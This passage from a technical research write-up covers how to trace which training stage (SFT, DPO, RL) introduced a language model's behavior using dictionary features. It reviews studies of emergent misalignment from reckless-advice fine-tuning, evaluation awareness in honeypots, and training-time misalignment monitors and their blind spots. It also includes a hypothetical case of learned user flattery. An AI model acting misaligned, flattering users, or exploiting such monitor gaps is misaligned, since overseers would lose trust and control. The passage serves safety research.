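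A quirk of the starting dictionary could turn a feature the same way in every run, so agreement between runs isn't enough to show that the model changed. The control also needs a null step, in which the dictionary at D is fine-tuned further on the base model, by the same amount and with the same data. If a feature turns just as far in the same direction in the null step, its shift isn't evidence of a change in the model. Repeating the dictionary fine-tuning on one fixed post-trained model, with the text in a different order, would separately measure the noise from the fine-tuning itself.

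Drift that is the same in every run would pass both checks. To correct for it, a researcher can find the rotation Q that best maps the base model's activations onto the new model's on ordinary text:

Q = the rotation that minimizes Σ ‖Q x_base − x_new‖²

The next step is to rotate the whole dictionary by Q before fine-tuning it on the new model, and to measure each feature's change from there. This also helps with the weakness of M noted earlier, because it moves even the features that never fire on ordinary text. Q should be fitted on one set of text and checked on another, since a rotation in thousands of dimensions has enough free parameters to fit noise. Q might also absorb a real change that affects most text.

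Applying Chen and colleagues' bound to each feature would not work with a few runs, because with four runs and 256,000 features, up to about 51,000 could fall outside their bands by chance. A better approach would be to test one number for the whole dictionary, such as how many features turn past the threshold, and then use agreement between runs to choose features to read and steer with.

With four post-training runs, both paths would take 13 dictionary fine-tuning runs instead of four, plus the null steps. Repeating the post-training would be harder because it requires the original data and recipe. OLMo 2 1B is promising because both are public. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* repeats its SFT and DPO stages with different seeds, and in one experiment changes only the DPO seed while keeping the SFT model fixed. That design could provide a separate range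 of run-to-run variation for DPO. But Chen and colleagues found no public dictionary trained on an OLMo 2 base model, so someone would have to train one first.

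## Which training stage introduced a behavior

Suppose every rerun of a model's DPO stage turns the same feature in the same direction, and that feature fires when the model misbehaves. Concluding that DPO introduced the misbehavior would still combine three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The feature first changed at this stage | Measurements at every earlier checkpoint on the same text, and a shift larger than reruns and null steps produce |
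| Effect | The feature affects the behavior | Adding and removing the feature changes the behavior more than equally strong interventions on other features do |
| Cause | This stage's data caused the behavior | Retraining without the stage or the suspected data makes the behavior disappear or become much rarer |

In a hypothetical version of the goblin habit, SFT turns a feature toward whimsical metaphors about creatures, and amplifying that feature makes the model mention goblins. But the model rarely mentions them on its own until a reward in the RL stage favors such metaphors. It is then true that the feature changed during SFT and that amplifying it produces the behavior, but removing the RL reward is what would stop the habit.

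Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, examines how the model's internal representations changed during training. It also reports separate experiments that inhibit representations of evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested) and examine the effects in honeypot scenarios, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and in longer simulated audits. Neither analysis can identify the training data responsible. Post-training combined several techniques, including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, and separating their contributions would require models trained without some of them.

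### Dating a change

A training stage introduced a behavior only if the behavior was absent before that stage, and absence is hard to check when the behavior is rare. If an earlier checkpoint already misbehaves in one reply out of a thousand, a sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no example. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 3,000 replies. With a smaller sample, a researcher may conclude that a later stage introduced the behavior when that stage only made it more common.

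The choice of checkpoints also matters, because a comparison of two snapshots can miss a change that appeared and then disappeared between them. When Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for dangerous capabilities, some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and others on cyber or autonomy tasks. Abilities evidently don't all rise steadily during training.

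The most detailed attempts to determine when features arose, using fine-tuned base dictionaries, concern language models that learn to process images. In February 2026, Naghashyar and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to LLaVA-MORE, which connects an image encoder to Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the Llama Scope dictionaries on the model's activations for 50,000 questions about images. Training on the text tokens alone took 3.2 million tokens per dictionary and left an average of 0.5% of the variance unexplained. Dictionaries trained on both text and image tokens left 3.2% unexplained after ten times as many tokens, and dictionaries trained from random starting values left 5.0%.

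A feature can turn for reasons that have nothing to do with images, so they also required it to respond when the model receives one. They called this measure visual energy:

E(i) = mean of fᵢ² over inputs that include an image

About 5% of the roughly one million features had both a visual energy above a small cutoff and a cosine similarity with their old direction in the lowest quarter. The researchers searched these for spatial-relation features by selecting those that fired more on questions with words such as "left" or "behind". They then replaced those questions with neutral prompts, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged, to exclude features that responded only to the words.

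Batra and colleagues, whose team includes the same researchers, applied the method to two more models and extended it to reading text in images and to unsafe requests. In PaliGemma 2, built on Gemma 2 2B, about 85,000 of more than 400,000 features had rotated strongly and had enough visual energy. Around 1,400 of those also passed the tests for spatial relations.

Visual energy is a weak filter for visual features, because a feature that responds only to the question still fires while an image is present. Batra and colleagues recognize this, so they also tested the features by keeping the question and changing the image. Replacing the image with a plain gray one reduced the average activation of the text-reading features by 36.8%, but that of the spatial features by only 8.3%. They conclude that the features depend on the image, and the activations do fall in every version of the test. But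 the spatial features kept more than 90% of their activation with the gray image, so most of their response seems to come from the question.

This makes it uncertain which training stage introduced the change. Both studies compare only the base dictionary with the final one, so some features may have turned because of the questions the model read while the dictionary was being fine-tuned. Neither study ran a control for this, but one would take little compute. The Gemma Scope dictionary could be fine-tuned on Gemma 2 2B while the model reads the same questions without images, and any features that turn as far in the same direction could be discarded.

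Noise in the dictionary training is a smaller concern here. Batra and colleagues checked that PaliGemma 2 features kept their indices, and also retrained the dictionaries for eight layers with a different seed and data order. The original and retrained versions of a feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and fewer than 0.5% of features best matched one with a different index.

For the ten spatial features they studied most closely, the average cosine between runs was 0.98. A feature had to fall below 0.881 relative to its base direction to count as strongly rotated. If a feature turned exactly that far in both runs and the two results had a cosine of 0.98, the agreement measure from the previous section would be

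(0.98 − 0.881²) / (1 − 0.881²) ≈ 0.91

so nearly all of its rotation would be reproducible. These reruns used a single trained copy of PaliGemma 2, though, and a second copy might have turned different features.

### Testing a feature before and after a stage

To test whether the features matter, Batra and colleagues removed their directions from the model's activations. For a direction v of length 1, they replaced each activation y with

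y − (y · v) v

at three points in every layer, but only on text tokens. Removing one of the ten main spatial features from PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy on questions about the matching relation by 12.3 points on average, while accuracy on general questions about images barely changed.

They also compared several rules for choosing the features to remove:

| Rule for choosing features | Change in spatial accuracy | Change in general accuracy |
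|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fires more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also has visual energy | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| Also turned strongly | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All of these, and still fires on neutral prompts | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the rotation requirement, the rules selected features that the model needs to answer any kind of question, and removing them did general damage. Adding the requirement eliminated that damage. This is good evidence that rotation can help find features with a specific effect, at least in combination with the neutral prompts, but it doesn't show that multimodal training created those features. Features that every task depends on may tend to rotate little during training, in which case the requirement would exclude them regardless of what the rotating features do.

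A further experiment comes closer to the question of stages. PaliGemma 2 has a public checkpoint from before its instruction tuning, which already has the image encoder. Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from this checkpoint and from the instruction-tuned one. Five of the ten show the range of results:

| Relation | Change in accuracy before instruction tuning | Change in accuracy after |
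|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.08 | −30.62 |
| Close to | −7.53 | −18.28 |
| Ahead of | −10.26 | −10.26 |
| Behind | +1.55 | −8.04 |
| Facing | +3.27 | −6.86 |
| Average of all ten | −3.16 | −12.34 |

The feature for "ahead of" mattered just as much before instruction tuning, so that stage can't have introduced its role. Removing the features for "behind" and "facing" slightly helped the earlier checkpoint and hurt the later one. Batra and colleagues conclude that training introduced these two abilities. They say the average effect grew roughly threefold, but that figure appears to count the two small gains as losses, since counting them as gains makes the increase almost fourfold.

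Testing the same features before and after a single training stage is a good design, but two things could exaggerate the contrast. First, the ten features are ranked by how much removing them hurt the instruction-tuned model. If the team also chose them for that reason, we would expect a smaller effect in any other checkpoint, and ten features chosen on the earlier checkpoint might show the reverse. Second, the removed directions come from a dictionary adapted to multimodal activations, and these features stood out because their directions had rotated. The earlier checkpoint may have represented the same relation along a somewhat different direction, which the intervention would only partly remove. Fitting a dictionary to the earlier checkpoint as well would address both problems.

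A small drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret if the earlier model was already close to guessing on these yes-or-no questions, because it had little accuracy to lose. The model might not have been able to do the task yet, or it might have been able to do it but not answer in the expected form.

This experiment also does not test the paper's broader conclusion that PaliGemma 2 mostly acquired its spatial features during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model. The earlier checkpoint already has an image encoder, so the experiment covers only instruction tuning. Testing inheritance would require giving Gemma 2 2B spatial questions about scenes described in words and removing the same features from that model.

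### Changing the training itself

Showing that particular data caused a behavior requires changing the data and training again. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They took four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, and had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to every prompt. They then trained one copy of each model on 1,000 dangerous answers and another on harmless answers to the same prompts, using three seeds, for 24 runs in all.

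On unrelated questions, the copies trained on dangerous advice gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.46% for the copies trained on harmless advice. The prompts, the number of examples and the training recipe were the same, so the training answers must have caused the difference. The harmless answers may also differ in style, because GPT-4o wrote them, but that seems unlikely to produce misaligned advice on other subjects.

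Replacing the dangerous examples in this way is better than deleting them, because deletion would have left the comparison model with less training, which could have caused some of the difference.

A large internal change is poor evidence of a harmful one. In the same runs, Nghiem and colleagues measured how far training moved each model's activations along seven directions related to alignment, such as honesty and power-seeking. The harmless training moved them 72% as far as the dangerous training did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen.

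Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematics dataset, one with SFT and one with RL, updating all the weights. They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. Public chat models usually go through SFT first and RL second, so the effect of RL in those models depends on what SFT did before it. Starting both copies from the same base model avoids this dependence.

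SFT and RL both improved mathematics, but SFT caused large drops in other subjects where RL did not. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after RL. On science questions from SciQ, Qwen3-4B fell from 78.5% to 51.8% after SFT and rose to 89.5% after RL. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the method, because SFT trains the model to imitate a teacher's full reasoning, while RL only scores final answers. Some of the damage from SFT might therefore come from the teacher's text.

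To see what had changed inside the models, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders, not base dictionaries. They scored each feature by the length of its direction in the trained model relative to its total length in both:

‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

Features that score near 1 seem specific to the trained model, and those that score near 0 seem specific to the base model. Most features scored about 0.5 in every case. SFT produced many more features at both extremes than RL did, and a crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that SFT introduces many specialized features and abandons some old ones, while RL mostly preserves what the base model had.

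SFT and RL clearly differ in their effects, but the conclusion about new and abandoned features is less certain. The crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which, as described earlier, can make features look exclusive to one model. A change in when an existing feature fires can have the same effect. SFT may therefore have made much larger changes than RL to when existing features fire, without adding or removing many features.

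At five points in each run, they also trained a crosscoder on the base model and the current checkpoint and listed the 50 features most specific to the checkpoint. The lists overlapped heavily during SFT and hardly at all during most of RL, which suggests that SFT forms its features early and RL keeps reordering them until late in training. But comparing the lists makes sense only if a feature's number means the same thing in all five crosscoders, and Shi and colleagues themselves warn that separately trained crosscoders can learn entirely different features. If the numbers don't match, the low overlap could come from the crosscoders rather than from RL. Stage-wise diffing would be a useful check because it keeps the numbers aligned.

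Shi and colleagues infer that the base models already had the relevant knowledge and that RL taught them to use it. For each of five question sets outside mathematics, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and listed the features that were more active in the RL model. Fifty features appeared in all five lists for Qwen3-4B, and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the collected questions. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the base models' wrong answers.

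That is plausible, but the choice of questions favors it. The RL model got every collected question right and the base model got every one wrong, so a disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On questions with four options, randomly switching the base model's answer to another option would correct a third of its errors, and several of the reported gains are about that size. The reported effects need to be compared with those of equally strong changes to randomly chosen features.

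Answer format may also matter. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance for five options. The model may have been able to solve many of the questions but failed to answer in the required format, and RL on mathematics could have improved its formatting. This would raise its scores on every multiple-choice test and look like better reasoning.

Some developers already have models that could support a claim about what caused a behavior. Anthropic tested both regular snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "helpful-only" ones, from which it had removed the harmlessness training and other safeguards. Comparing the two kinds could show whether harmlessness training as a whole produced a behavior, but not which part of it was responsible. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had changed the written specifications, data and algorithms of its safety training at the same time.

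### Watching for a change during a stage

A developer would prefer to notice a harmful change while a training stage is still running. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor to do this and used a frozen SAE as one of the baselines.

Their monitor used the seven alignment-related directions, which they found by comparing a model's activations under opposing system prompts, such as one describing a safe assistant and one describing an assistant without safety constraints. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps, averaged its activations over 115 neutral prompts, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction since the start. A small statistical model, calibrated on earlier runs, used these shifts to predict the share of misaligned answers. The monitor flagged a checkpoint when the prediction exceeded 6%.

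On 468 checkpoints from training data not used for calibration, it missed 4 of the 217 that exceeded 6% (a 1.8% miss rate) and raised 5 false alarms. The SAE baseline missed 69 (31.8%) and raised 50.

This is weak evidence against base dictionaries in general. The SAE had only 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and it trained in seconds on a small sample. It also encoded the average of the 115 activations rather than each one, which can miss a feature that fires on only a few prompts. OpenAI found its persona features in GPT-4o with a dictionary of 2.1 million features. Public dictionaries exist for at least two of the four model families in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, so someone could repeat the comparison with full-sized ones.

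Even the better monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became misaligned, it raised the alarm before the behavior crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The internal change and the behavior therefore usually appeared within the same ten-step interval. The monitor is useful for deciding when to run a slower behavioral test, as Nghiem and colleagues recommend.

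Two of the monitor's failures matter for a model trained in several stages. When calibrated on clean models, it never raised an alarm in runs that began from an already misaligned model. It measures movement since the start of the current run, so a problem from an earlier stage is already part of its baseline. It also missed about 22% of the misaligned checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights. In that setting the activations had moved most of the way within ten steps, while in the LoRA runs, which were the majority, they moved gradually over about 60 steps. The team leaves open whether the same directions would work for RL.

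### A procedure for a base, SFT, DPO and RL chain

None of the published studies covered here has applied this approach across a full chain of post-training stages to find which one introduced a behavior. The following procedure combines the parts of their methods that have worked. It assumes access to all four checkpoints, the training data and a base dictionary.

1. Measure the behavior at every checkpoint, with enough replies to detect it when it is rare. Give the base model a few example exchanges in the prompt, since it may otherwise continue the question instead of answering it.
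2. Choose the text once and run it through all four models. It should include ordinary documents, samples of each stage's training data, and transcripts with and without the behavior. For DPO, use both the preferred and the rejected answers. For RL, use replies written by the model before the stage as well as after it.
3. Apply the base dictionary unchanged to every checkpoint. Record which features fire more or less on the same tokens, and read the tokens where the reconstruction error rises most. This finds old features with a new use, which may not turn at all.
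4. Fine-tune the base dictionary on the base model until its features stop turning. Any feature that had not settled would otherwise turn at the next opportunity, which is SFT, and make that stage look more important than it was.
5. Fit the dictionaries for stage-wise diffing at each stage, following both paths:

| Stage | Start | Data first | Model first | Final, once for each path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
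| SFT | Base model, ordinary text | Base model, SFT data | SFT model, ordinary text | SFT model, SFT data |
| DPO | SFT model, ordinary text | SFT model, DPO data | DPO model, ordinary text | DPO model, DPO data |
| RL | DPO model, ordinary text | DPO model, RL data | RL model, ordinary text | RL model, RL data |

The model-first dictionary from one stage is the starting dictionary for the next, so feature numbers stay aligned across all stages. Three stages take 12 fine-tuning runs, plus at least one null step per stage. If the post-training can be repeated, the rerun band takes additional runs.

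6. Compare each feature's direction across every stage, and also from the base model to the final one. A feature that turns 30 degrees at each of three stages has a cosine of 0.87 each time and never falls below the 0.7 threshold. If each turn is in a new direction, the total cosine is 0.87³, or about 0.65, which does. No single stage introduced such a change, and a search that looks only at single stages would miss it.
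7. Steer with the candidate features at the checkpoints before and after the stage, using each checkpoint's own version of the direction. Compare the results with those for random features, and report how often the behavior occurs without steering.
8. Retrain the stage with the suspected examples replaced by matched harmless ones, run the later stages as before, and measure the behavior again over several seeds.

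Chat templates can distort the results of step 5. In most recipes, SFT is the first stage that uses the template's markers, so features that fire on the markers will turn at SFT regardless of what the answers contain, and many conversational behaviors will seem to begin there. Running the base model on the same templated text helps, because the change of format then appears in the data-first dictionary before the model changes. Analyzing the markers separately from the words also helps, as does repeating the main comparisons with the conversations written as plain dialogue. Another check is to run SFT on bland conversations in the template. Features that turn as much in that model as in the real SFT model reflect the format more than anything specific to the real SFT data.

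The order of the stages complicates any claim about cause. In an invented example, a model flatters its users in a certain share of replies, depending on which stages it went through:

| Training | Share of replies with flattery |
|---|---|
| Base model only | 0% |
| SFT only | 0% |
| RL only | 0% |
| SFT, then RL | 20% |

Removing either SFT or RL eliminates the flattery, so this test would attribute all 20 points to each stage. Measuring the checkpoints in order would attribute them only to RL, because no flattery was visible after SFT. The data indicate that the two stages produced the flattery together. SFT may have taught the model to write a few flattering replies, too rare to notice, which RL then rewarded. The only way to find such a combination is to retrain with one stage changed at a time, and then with both changed.

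Removing a whole stage also changes the model that the next stage starts from. RL that starts from a base model will sample and reward different replies, and it may fail completely if the base model rarely produces a usable answer. This is another reason to replace a stage's data rather than remove the stage.

A base model may have an ability that it never shows when asked normally, so a stage that teaches it to follow instructions will seem to introduce that ability. The example exchanges in step 1 and the steering in step 7 both test whether the base model already had it. If steering the base model produces the behavior, and the feature also fires on ordinary text in that model, the stage more likely increased the feature's use than created the feature.

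The last step requires more retraining when the suspected stage is earlier. Testing the RL data means repeating only RL from the DPO checkpoint. Testing the DPO data means repeating DPO and RL, and testing the SFT data means repeating all three stages. A researcher with limited compute should therefore use the earlier steps to narrow the search, and can test RL first because ruling it out takes the least retraining. Outside researchers can repeat these stages only if the model's developers have published the data and training recipe as well as the checkpoints. If only the weights are available, they can still apply the base dictionary to each checkpoint and steer with its features. This gives evidence about when the behavior appeared and how the features affect it, but not about what caused it.
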